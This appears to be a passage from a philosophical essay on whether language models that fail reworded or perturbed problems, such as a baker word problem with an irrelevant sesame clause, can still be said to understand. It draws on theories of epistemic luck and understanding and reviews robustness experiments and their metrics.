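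Unlike the other participants, those who rated their expertise in epistemology as high gave lower ratings for understanding as well as knowledge when luck was involved, which favours Grimm and Khalifa over Pritchard. But there were only 24 of them, divided between the two versions. Carter and colleagues, two of whom had previously defended Pritchard's position, suggest that these participants may have absorbed the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes. That may be true, but the same kind of explanation could account for philosophers who agree with Pritchard.

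In one story, a man learns to change a light bulb from an accurate manual. Participants were more willing to say that he knew how to do it when the other manuals on the shelf were fakes (5.80) than when all the manuals were accurate (4.93). Luck seems unlikely to improve anyone's know-how, so this result raises doubts about the ratings themselves. The researchers suspect that asking about two kinds of knowledge at once led participants to contrast them.

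### What intuitions can establish

These surveys show how people use the word "understand", so they can refute a philosopher's claim that everyone would describe a case in a certain way. They cannot show that the ordinary use is the best one. Appealing to experts does not settle which use is best because, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge, philosophical intuitions are difficult to check against anything except other intuitions. An astronomer can test a new telescope on objects she has already seen through an old one, but nobody has an independent list of who understands what.

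Wilkenfeld and colleagues suggest that different uses of "know" and "understand" would serve different purposes. If we use these words to pick out people who would also be right in similar circumstances, we should withhold both from people who were merely lucky. If we use "understand" to credit someone with a sensible and coherent view, we should ignore luck she could not have detected. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's next answer has the first purpose, while someone asking whether the model's solution to this problem made sense is closer to the second.

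All the characters in these stories are people, apart from Swampman, who looks and talks like one. Readers probably assume that they have many ordinary abilities the stories don't mention. If Rebecca can explain the Comanche dominance, we expect her to cope with a reworded question about it, but we can't take that for granted with a language model.

### Four readings of a brittle success

A model that answers 14 to the plain baker problem and 12 to the sesame version may have reached 14 in several ways, which involve different kinds of luck.

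The model may have used a sound method on a problem that happened to be favourably worded. Suppose it adds the rolls because they all go into bags, and divides by six because each bag holds six. A clause about toppings would have disrupted this reasoning, but the problem had none. If distracting clauses are common where the model works, its success resembles Henry's. If they are rare, the model is more like the visitor to an ordinary zoo, for whom painted mules are too remote a possibility to matter. Kvanvig and Pritchard would both allow that the model understands despite its luck with the wording.

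Not all critics of environmental luck would reach the opposite verdict. By Khalifa's standard, the model is more like Nero than Henry. Henry could have formed the same belief while looking at a façade, whereas the model gives a different number when the sesame problem adds a sentence. The model was lucky in the wording it received, which may be harmless. Khalifa's other complaint about Nero is more damaging. A model that is as likely to subtract the sesame rolls as to ignore them may be unable to distinguish a good reason for an answer from a bad one. If so, it lacks an ability that understanding requires, whether or not anyone ever asks it about sesame seeds.

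Alternatively, a faulty method may have reached the right answer by accident. Suppose the model adds 36 and 48 and gets 90, then divides 90 by six and gets 14. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out. This is intervening luck, so Pritchard would deny that the model understands why the answer is 14. Kvanvig tolerates luck, but the model would not meet his conditions either. His Comanche reader has true beliefs that fit together, and only their origin is accidental. The model's working contains false steps, so it fails his requirement of truth regardless of luck.

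The model may also have memorised the answer. If the baker problem was in its training data, the model was lucky to be asked that question. This may be no worse than evidential luck, and someone can know an answer in this way without understanding it, like the child who copies from a trustworthy neighbour. Grimm gives the example of someone who learns from reliable testimony that a cup of coffee spilled because a woman's knee jostled the table. That person may know this and still be unable to say whether the coffee would also have spilled with a harder knock, or with none. Similarly, a model that has only memorised "14" lacks understanding because it does not grasp how the answer depends on the rolls and the bags.

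Finally, the model may have a stable but narrow method, such as combining every number in a problem in the way the wording suggests. This works whenever every number is relevant. If nearly all the problems the model is given are like this, its correct answers aren't lucky, just as a child who can divide whole numbers but has never seen fractions doesn't get whole-number problems right by luck.

The narrow method can still become lucky if the surroundings change. If most problems contained irrelevant numbers, the model would resemble Claudius, whose way of explaining fires fits only one house in the city. Boyd would then deny that the model understands even the problem it gets right. Pritchard could reply that the right operations still produced the right answer. But only the surroundings would have changed, as with the Covid classifier when SARS arrives.

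| How the model reached 14 | Kind of luck | Does the luck threaten understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method, favourable wording | Environmental, if distracting clauses are common | No for Kvanvig and Pritchard; yes for Boyd if the way the model connects the facts could easily have failed to hold; perhaps harmless for Khalifa |
| Faulty method, errors cancel out | Intervening | Yes for Pritchard; for Kvanvig the false steps are the problem |
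| Memorised answer | Perhaps only evidential | No, but an isolated answer is not understanding |
| Stable but narrow method | None, if the problems it meets suit it | No, though the method may be too narrow for understanding |

The argument from luck is most convincing when a model's errors cancel out, but the false steps already show that something is wrong with its grasp of the problem. When the method is sound and the wording happened to be favourable, the argument depends on the disputed claim that environmental luck excludes understanding. If the model memorised the answer or used a narrow method, any lack of understanding must be due to something other than luck.

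## Whether understanding requires success across altered cases

A model that fails the sesame problem may lack understanding for a reason unrelated to luck. Perhaps understanding the plain baker problem requires being able to handle others like it. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) survey the abilities that philosophers have connected with understanding. They report that Alison Hills lists giving principled explanations and handling new and counterfactual cases, that Stephen Grimm also lists handling counterfactual cases, and that Henk de Regt lists making reliable predictions.

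Someone who understands why the baker fills 14 bags could therefore work out that she would fill 15 if she made six more rolls, and 12 if each bag held seven. They could also see that the sesame seeds make no difference.

A list of abilities does not settle how they are related to understanding. If "robust success" means getting things right across a range of altered cases, there are three possibilities:

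- Constitution: robust success is what understanding consists in.
- Consequence: understanding is something else, which normally produces robust success.
- Evidence: robust success is only a sign of understanding.

These claims have different implications for the model that answers 12. If constitution is true and the sesame problem belongs to the required range, the model's understanding is at best incomplete. If consequence is true, either the model does not understand or something interfered, as a headache might interfere with a mathematician's arithmetic. If success is only evidence, the failure makes understanding less likely. (Hours of practice might produce both understanding and good marks, for example, and the marks would then be a sign of understanding without being an effect of it.)

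We cannot decide between the three claims by looking at how people ordinarily talk about understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade. She concludes from a later failure that she had not understood it earlier, and this conclusion makes sense on all three claims.

### Understanding as competence

Robert Brandom accepts constitution. As Queloz and Beckmann describe his view, understanding is practical mastery. On this view, a mathematics student should practise making the right moves until she has mastered them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of the notion of understanding worth caring about, and recommends concentrating on it in both people and machines. This differs slightly from Brandom's view, because someone could agree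 with Koralus about what matters and still think the word "understanding" refers to something else.

Queloz and Beckmann object that competence can have sources other than understanding. Achilles was robustly competent in battle, but mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes. This shows that robust success in general is not enough for understanding. The objection is weaker against Brandom, because he is talking about mastery of inferences, which is not how Achilles won his fights.

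They also point out that a student can get full marks in an exam by rote. Brandom can reply that exam results are only a sample of what a student can do, and that a student who would fail on other questions has not mastered the subject.

A harder case for Brandom is a machine that would pass every test in a wide range without working anything out. A table could list the answer to every version of the baker problem with 1 to 100 morning rolls, 1 to 100 afternoon rolls, and bags of 2 to 12. All 110,000 entries would be correct, but most people would deny that a device that looks them up understands division. Anyone who agrees has to say that understanding depends on how a system succeeds as well as how widely.

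These objections all concern whether robust success is sufficient for understanding, but the inference from brittleness only requires that it be necessary. The case of the mathematician with a headache is a better objection to that requirement, since she fails to divide correctly today but still understands division. A defender of constitution therefore has to count what she would do in suitable conditions, and say which conditions are suitable.

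### A concept for finding competent people

Queloz and Beckmann separate the concept of understanding from the state it refers to. They suggest that people developed the concept because they needed to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. For both purposes, people were looking for robust competence, which is hard to observe because we usually see only a few of a person's past performances, mostly in routine conditions. Asking a doctor to explain a diagnosis is quicker than following her patients for ten years, and we may learn more from her explanation about how she would treat an unusual case.

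On this account, people are looking for a mental model, an internal representation whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid circulating through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so he can predict which repair will work on a car he has never seen.

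Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a domain and helps to predict and compress data about it. Robust success is a consequence of having such a model, and therefore evidence of it. They list five signs of understanding:

- explaining the principles concisely
- predicting new data accurately
- solving hard problems that one has not seen before
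- answering questions about what would happen if things were different
- making errors that follow a pattern

They include the last sign because a person's errors should reflect the limits of her mental model, whereas someone without understanding fails erratically.

The sesame mistake does follow a pattern, since the model subtracts a number that the problem mentions. Whether this counts in the model's favour depends on what the pattern reflects. Queloz and Beckmann compare the astronomer Johannes Kepler with a stenographer. Kepler found a regularity in how the planets move, which let him reduce Tycho Brahe's records to three laws. A stenographer could also shorten the records by abbreviating the words that recur in them, but this regularity is only in the notation and wouldn't help predict where Venus will be next month. The rule "use every number in the problem" is closer to the stenographer's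 kind of regularity, because it describes how textbook authors write problems and has nothing to do with rolls or bags.

The five signs are fallible, and Queloz and Beckmann claim only that it is difficult, at least for humans, to show all of them consistently without a mental model. A language model has been trained on many explanations of division, so its ability to explain division may be a weaker sign than the same ability in a child. Answers to unfamiliar problems are harder to copy from a text, so altered questions matter more for judging models than for judging people.

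### Freeborn's two tests

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that could apply to people, machines or organisations. A system understands some property of a target, such as the number of bags the baker fills, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
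- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, such as fixed rules for turning a question into the network's input and its output into an answer.
- The system can use the model to derive at least approximately correct claims about the property.

He gives two tests for memorisation. The robustness test uses a set Π of perturbations that change only features irrelevant to the property. Let p̂(*S*, ω) be the answer that system *S* gives in situation ω, and let π(ω) be the same situation after perturbation π. A system that has not memorised its answers should satisfy

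p̂(*S*, ω) ≈ p̂(*S*, π(ω)) for every ω in the intended domain and every π in Π.

If ω is the plain baker problem and π adds the sesame clause, a model that changes its answer from 14 to 12 fails. Like adherence, the test uses only edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, so a program that always prints 14 passes. Freeborn presents the test as a necessary condition. His other conditions exclude such a program because it cannot derive the right answer when the baker makes more rolls.

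The compression test is based on the idea that someone who has found a real regularity can describe the data more briefly. Let *D* be the data, *H* a hypothesis about them, and *L* the length of a description in bits. The hypothesis compresses the data if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*).

The second term is whatever remains to be recorded once the hypothesis is known, such as exceptions. A lookup table does not compress anything, because every new example needs a new entry. Freeborn therefore asks whether the description of a system's method grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

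Compression is not enough for understanding either. A rule that identifies gulls by the water behind them is very short, but it is about backgrounds rather than gulls. Freeborn counts only the compression of regularities that hold across the relevant perturbations. He concludes that understanding comes in degrees, and that a system understands more the wider the range of perturbations under which it still succeeds and the more it compresses the target's stable structure.

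This makes robust success part of the measure of understanding, so his view is close to constitution, although he also requires an internal model. He acknowledges that people's interests determine which perturbations count as preserving the relevant structure, so his definition faces the same problem of deciding which altered questions are close to the baker problem. But because the definition is graded, a model that fails the sesame version may still have some understanding of the plain one, though less than a model that passes both.

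### A network that learns to add

One of Freeborn's examples is a small network that learns modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. He used 113 as the divisor, so the answer to 110 + 5 is 2, the remainder of 115. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs. He trained the network on a random 60% of them and kept the rest for testing.

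The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the unseen pairs. Many training steps later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply until it was nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. They usually take it to mean that the network first memorises many of the training pairs and later finds a general method.

This task illustrates both tests. Changing 110 + 5 to 111 + 4 leaves the sum the same, so a system that has learned the rule should answer 2 both times. A system that has memorised only the first pair has no basis for answering the second. For the compression test, listing the answers to the roughly 7,660 training pairs takes about 52,000 bits, at 6.8 bits each. The rule, written in code as "(a+b)%113", takes 72 bits, at eight bits for each of its nine characters. This comparison leaves out the bits needed to describe the programming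 language, but including them would not close the gap.

Freeborn examined the network's scores as well as its accuracy. For each possible answer, the network gives every pair of numbers a score, and these scores form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. Fourier analysis can rewrite any such table as a sum of regular waves. A table of memorised special cases would normally need waves of many different frequencies. The trained network's scores were concentrated in a few frequencies, as one would expect if they depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers. Freeborn concludes that the network is right "for the right kind of reason".

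The result shows only that a system can understand one small area well, and that it can come to do so after a period when its correct answers depended largely on memory. The network always divides by 113 and cannot be asked about any other divisor, and Freeborn himself says that nothing suggests a general grasp of arithmetic.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks most networks do not get as far as the addition network. His *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that they often understand real features of a subject, but piece by piece, without a small set of principles that covers all of it. He gives three reasons. Large networks are flexible enough to fit their training data with a patchwork of local rules. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find such a patchwork before anything more general. And once the patchwork makes few errors, training provides little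 pressure to replace it. The addition network improved partly because its training penalised large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier work found that such networks go on memorising without this penalty.

The hypothesis offers an explanation of brittleness. Networks of the kind Freeborn analyses divide their possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. A small change that makes no difference to the question can move an input into a region with a different formula. A network may also rely on a shortcut in its training data, as the Covid classifiers did. Its internal variables often do not match those that people use to describe the subject, and it may mix several factors so that it cannot reuse one without the others.

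If this is right, a brittle success can show real but local understanding. Freeborn is cautious about extending the hypothesis. He does not claim networks can never do better, and his four main examples are small or specialised systems. He argues that language models raise two further questions, whether they understand language and whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world. The baker problem involves both questions.

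### From brittleness to a lack of understanding

In a 2023 passage that Queloz and Beckmann quote, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote that the brittleness of AI systems is among the "key indicators of their lack of understanding". By brittleness they mean unpredictable errors and a failure to generalise robustly. The word "indicators" suggests that they treat brittleness as evidence, so their inference does not require robustness to be part of what understanding is.

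Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the reasoning more formally. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor had assumed that she understood arithmetic. Now he wonders whether she has been cheating, or has memorised the answers to questions that he reuses. Grzankowski and colleagues call the corresponding argument about models the Robustness Strategy:

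1. If a model has some cognitive capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is sufficient.
2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion depends on what "sufficient" means. If a capability is strictly sufficient for a task, anything that fails the task lacks the capability, and the conclusion could be much stronger. If it is sufficient only when nothing interferes, a system that fails may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but something interfered. The cautious conclusion fits this second reading, so the argument's strength depends on how likely interference is.

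A failure is strong evidence against understanding only if a model that understands would be unlikely to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we think there is a 50% chance that a model understands the baker problem. If it understands, it has a 10% chance of failing the sesame version, and if it does not, a 70% chance. After it fails, the probability that it understands falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. But if the sesame version is so confusing that even a model that understands would fail half the time, and the 70% figure stays the same, the probability falls only to about 42%.

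### Four objections

Grzankowski and colleagues think the Robustness Strategy is harder to apply than its users assume, though they do not reject it. One reason is that a model can be competent at a task and still fail it. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The error would then come from how the model receives the word, rather than from an inability to count.

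This explanation does not carry over easily to the sesame problem, because the model receives every word of the added clause. A better candidate is that the problem makes an extra demand, since the model must also decide which numbers are relevant, and it could be good at division but bad at this. But if we are asking whether the model understands why the answer is 14, deciding which numbers are relevant is part of that understanding, not an extra demand.

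They also point out that psychologists do not take people's predictable reasoning mistakes as proof that people cannot reason. A mistake that people also make is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason at all.

A further objection concerns test questions that were in a model's training data. A critic who wants to show that a model has memorised its answers would ideally identify the questions it has seen, but companies rarely publish their training data. Researchers can write new questions instead, but a model might answer these from memory too if they differ from old ones only in the characters' names, and it is unclear how different a question has to be. This is a bigger problem for inferring understanding from success than for inferring memorisation from failure. If a model solves a problem but fails when only the names change, memory becomes a much more plausible explanation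 of the original success, because new names add almost nothing that could interfere with solving the problem.

The last objection is that people can describe a capability broadly or narrowly. A very demanding account of belief, for example, requires a believer to feel uncomfortable when the evidence goes against her, while a very permissive one allows that a chess computer has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the Robustness Strategy depends on difficult decisions about which features are essential to a capability. For the baker problem, "can divide 84 by six", "can solve word problems" and "understands why the answer is 14" are different abilities, and the sesame failure is evidence against only some of them.

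### When failure narrows the ability

A later failure undermines our explanation of an earlier success if a rival explanation better accounts for both. For example, memorising the tutor's questions would explain why his student got good marks with him and poor marks elsewhere. If she had failed only the questions about fractions, memorisation would not explain why she did well on everything else, and the tutor should conclude that she understands less arithmetic than he thought.

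The same reasoning applies to a model that answers 14 to the plain baker problem. Its correct answers in other cases matter as much as its errors.

| Results on altered versions | Likely explanation of the answer 14 | Effect on the ability ascribed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails whenever the numbers change | It memorised the answer | Removes it |
| Handles new numbers and wording, but fails when there is an irrelevant number | It uses every number, or it divides well but selects badly | Narrows it, or replaces it with a shortcut |
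| Handles irrelevant numbers, but fails with very large ones | A sound method that breaks down in long calculations | Narrows it |
| Makes rare errors with no common feature | A sound method with occasional slips | Leaves it nearly unchanged |

The failures in the second row are consistent with both explanations. A further test could use a problem that depends on a number the text does not state. If the baker fills two bags a day for a week, for example, the solver has to supply the seven days. A model that only combines the printed numbers would fail, while one that represents the situation but is easily distracted might succeed.

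Narrowing an ability whenever a model fails is risky, because anyone could protect the claim that a model understands division by adding "except with sesame seeds", then "except with raisins", and so on. Freeborn's compression test suggests a limit. Each exception lengthens the description, until it is no shorter than a list of the model's results. A useful narrow description, such as "can divide when every number given is relevant", is short and predicts how the model will do on untried questions.

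Understanding can be limited in accuracy as well as in range. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Catherine Elgin's example of a seven- or eight-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. Elgin thinks this is not strictly true, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Yet the child has some grasp of evolution. Freeborn's example of limited range is a physicist who can catch a ball. She has a tacit understanding of how balls move, although she would probably miss one on the moon. If understanding required success in every possible case, she would not understand how balls move even on Earth.

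### Abilities that are present but blocked

According to a traditional philosophical analysis, having an ability means that one would succeed if one tried. A pianist with her hands tied is a counterexample, since she would fail but can still play the piano in the sense of having the ability. One repair is to require only that she would succeed if she tried in suitable conditions. For a language model, we also need a substitute for trying. A natural substitute is that the prompt has set the model to work on the task in question and not a similar one.

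A model can fail even though it has an ability in roughly this sense. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) shows that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can leave an earlier ability in place and cover it with what the researchers call a wrapper. When they removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model did well on its original task again. Its earlier failures would have suggested that the ability was gone.

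*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports a gap between what models can produce and what they produce unasked. When the researchers explicitly asked for a type of solution that does not work through causes, three models supplied it in 80% to 87% of trials. This is weaker evidence of a blocked ability because there were only 30 trials per model, the researchers added them after planning the main study, and a model may leave out a type of solution because nothing in the prompt called for it.

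*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to tell a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but did not use it. It also raises the possibility that researchers refine their prompts so much that the prompts help to create the performance. Suppose a model solves the sesame problem only after someone tells it to ignore what is on top of the rolls. It evidently can add and divide, but the instruction has supplied the judgment that the sesame clause was supposed to test. A more general instruction, such as "check which facts matter", leaves that judgment to the model, so success after it is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

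On the constitution view, "robust success" has to include what a system would do in suitable conditions, because abilities can be blocked. Blocked abilities fit more easily with the consequence view, which already allows for interference. On either view, someone who claims that an ability is blocked should be able to say what is blocking it and show that the ability returns when the obstacle is removed.

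### A student who understands fractions only with pizza

Dana is ten and good at fractions when they are about food. She says that half a pizza and a quarter of a pizza make three quarters, and explains that the half can be cut into two quarters. She also handles new amounts, cakes, and pizzas cut into eight. But when her teacher writes ½ + ¼ on the board, or asks about half an hour and a quarter of an hour, she adds the tops and the bottoms and answers 2/6. This is less than the half she started with, and she would reject such an answer if the question were about pizza.

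On Brandom's view, Dana does not understand fractions, because she has not mastered them. She has mastered the inferences people make when they share food, and she understands those. Koralus would advise her teacher to find out what she is competent at, and not to worry about whether to call it "understanding".

The child probably has some understanding under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, in both senses of the question, because her explanation suggests that she has a mental model of how parts make up a whole. Her understanding of fractions is shallow because the model does not yet extend to numbers or time. Queloz and Beckmann could distinguish her from a classmate who has memorised the same pizza answers but cannot explain them, even before either child faced an unfamiliar question. Brandom would distinguish the two children by what they could do with new pizzas.

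By Freeborn's standard, Dana passes the robustness test if the perturbations change only the food or the number of slices, but fails if they also change the setting. She therefore understands fractions to a limited degree, and her understanding is fractured, because she uses one method for pizzas and an unrelated one for symbols. A single method would be shorter to describe and would work for both.

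By Mitchell and Krakauer's inference, the student's errors on the board would be evidence that she does not understand fractions. Grzankowski and colleagues would first want to know whether the notation confuses her. Confusion about notation would explain her mistake with ½ + ¼, but not her mistake about the half hour if the teacher asked that question aloud.

Dana does better if we use the abilities Hills describes to ask a narrower question, whether she understands why this particular answer is right. She can explain why a half and a quarter of a pizza make three quarters, and can say what would happen with other slices. That is good reason to think she understands it, even if she can't do the same with clocks.

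Suppose the teacher now says "imagine the hour is a pizza", and Dana answers "three quarters of an hour". She already had the ability she needed but had not applied it to hours. If she soon makes the comparison by herself, her understanding now extends to a new setting. If she needs the hint every time, she still relies on the teacher to see that an hour can be divided like a pizza.

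## Experiments that alter the questions put to models

Dana's teacher found the limits of her understanding by asking about clocks as well as pizzas. Researchers similarly test language models by repeating a question, rewording it, adding material to it, or changing it so that a different answer is correct. These experiments measure different things, and only some help show whether a correct answer was lucky.

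### What each experiment measures

Suppose a researcher asks a model the baker problem *r* times unchanged, then asks it *k* edited versions that have the same answer and *m* that have a different one. She also has the model's results on a benchmark of *N* questions.

| Experiment | Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same question *r* times | Times the most common answer appears ÷ *r* | Stability with the question fixed |
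| *k* answer-preserving edits | Correct answers ÷ *k* | Adherence and globalised safety |
| *m* answer-changing edits | 1 − (repeats of the old answer ÷ *m*) | Sensitivity |
| A benchmark of *N* questions | Correct answers ÷ *N* | Reliability over questions of that kind |

The repetition measure does not take correctness into account, so a model that answers 12 in all 100 runs gets a perfect score even if 12 is wrong. The measure for edits that change the correct answer gives credit for any new number, right or wrong, so a test of globalised safety must also count correct answers to the changed questions. This measure is also broader than Nozick's own condition, which concerns only the closest case in which the correct answer changes.

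If each question comes in several wordings, there are two ways to score a model:

- average accuracy = correct answers ÷ (questions × wordings)
- all-variants accuracy = questions answered correctly in every wording ÷ questions

These can differ widely. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions in five wordings.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all five wordings | 90 | 50 |
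| Questions right in four of the five | 0 | 50 |
| Questions right in none | 10 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| All-variants accuracy | 90% | 50% |

If the other wordings are nearby, none of Model A's correct answers is lucky. Model B gets one wording wrong in each of 50 questions, so its correct answers to those questions are lucky by Heller's standard but not by Pritchard's 2005 standard.

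All-variants accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, can fall but not rise as researchers add wordings. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all 100 wordings right for only about 37% of questions. Figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used about the same number of wordings.

### Rewording the question

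*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. The newest models came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, so none is current. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. They turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

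Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original questions right and averaged 89.7% over all the wordings. Results on individual questions were much less stable. The researchers graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the two grades differed on 16.5% of the questions, but its accuracy was almost the same by either grade (52.3% and 52.7%) because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the worst combination of model and test, 47% of questions had conflicting results across wordings.

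A model that fails a question's original wording but answers most paraphrases correctly was unlucky in the wording. Faghih and colleagues treat success on even one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. That is plausible for an obscure fact, which is hard to guess, but less plausible for a question with only two or three likely answers.

Some of the conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases. People checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and confirmed that the two had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases, depending on the test. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The researchers report that a stricter check by several judges did not change their conclusions.

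*perturber* (2026) documents flips of this kind in twelve multiple-choice science questions. Models answered these questions correctly until someone made an edit that a user could easily make by accident. The answer options stayed the same, and a separate model judged each edited question equivalent to the original. Because the researchers selected cases in which the answer changed, these cases show that such flips happen but not how often.

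*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to write paraphrases that bring out factual errors. The researchers tested its paraphrases on a range of models, including GPT-5. The more capable models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but they still failed a noticeable number of questions when scored on the worst paraphrase of each.

Success on longer tasks may depend less on wording. In *Reveree* (2026), agents (models that can use tools and take many steps) had to work out how a program functions and find a flag, a string of text hidden in it. The researchers then renamed the challenges each agent had solved, reworded their descriptions and ran the agent again. On one set, picoCTF, this changed no model's solve rate by more than 5 points. Solve rates also fell on a second set, NYU-CTF, but the agents still solved most of the challenges. This may be because the program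 itself stayed the same, and the agent could examine it however it was described.

Two details complicate this result. Agents could recall some picoCTF flags from the description alone, so an agent that still solved a reworded challenge may have relied on memory. The researchers also reran only challenges that an agent had already solved, so chance could only lower its score. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each challenge would fail about a tenth of them on a second run even if the wording stayed the same.

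### Seven kinds of perturbation

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven kinds of edit to the same questions. She started from the 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had turned into templates, and used a language model to write altered versions. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of these, leaving 4,473. Six kinds of edit preserve the answer: rewording, spelling errors and other noise, changes of format, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the problem.

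Each kind has five levels. For most kinds, a higher level means more of the text has changed. For conflicting instructions, the levels run from a mild suggestion to a supposed command from an administrator. For unanswerable questions, the levels are five different reasons why no answer exists.

Golsefid gives edits that change more of the text more weight:

Stability = Σ(correctᵢ × changeᵢ) ÷ Σ changeᵢ

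Here correctᵢ is 1 if the model gets test *i* right and 0 otherwise, and changeᵢ is the fraction of the character sequence that the edit altered. Unanswerable questions can also earn partial credit. Suppose two edits each change 10% of a problem and a third edit changes 40%. A model that gets only the first two right has an accuracy of 67% but a stability of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%.

She also defines a *collapse point*, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The table gives each model's stability, with its collapse point in brackets if it had one.

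| Perturbation | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Spelling errors and noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Format | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
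| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

All four are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, but irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed at the lowest level. So not every language model is prone to the sesame mistake, even among models that are no longer new.

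Both measures can mislead. Stability depends on how many characters change, so a long, harmless paragraph counts for more than a short clause designed to mislead. The collapse point uses a lower accuracy threshold for weaker models, 58% for Phi-4-mini and 78% for o4-mini, so a score of 70% would count as a collapse only for o4-mini.

Every model's performance collapsed when problems contained conflicting instructions, but what these failures show is debatable. Suppose someone adds to the baker problem, "Ignore the afternoon rolls." Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct. A model that answers 6 has divided 36 by six correctly and followed the added instruction. It may have misjudged which instruction to follow, which is a different fault from misunderstanding division.

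### When the right response changes

The unanswerable questions test whether a model stops giving an answer that is no longer correct. Results varied with the reason the question had no answer.

| Why no answer exists | Share of cases in which models refused or objected |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| The question cites invented evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
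| The question concerns something invented | 33–67% |
| The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

These models would probably detect the omission if the baker problem left out the number of afternoon rolls, but most would probably carry on with the arithmetic if it said that she sold 100 of her 84 rolls. The strongest of the four, o4-mini, did no better than GPT-4o mini on impossible premises, and the weakest did best. Golsefid's instructions asked for a final number in a fixed format. This may have made the models less likely to point out problems, but they still did so when information was missing.

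These failures count against globalised safety, but they count against sensitivity only where a model repeated its original answer. Golsefid does not report how often that happened.

### Removing what a reader needs

Some edits remove the information a person would need to answer. If a model still answers correctly, it must be relying on something else.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried this on *natural language inference*, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, they deleted all the nouns or shuffled the words. They tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, which are much more recent than the models in the other experiments.

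They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = 100 × (score after the edit − chance) ÷ (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. RoBERTa, an older model trained for the task, scored 87.8% on MNLI, a well-known set of sentence pairs. Without nouns, its *R* was 72, which corresponds to a score of about 73%. For all the systems that answered directly, *R* ranged from 36 to 72 on MNLI, but only from 14 to 29 on ANLI, a set of sentences written to fool strong models.

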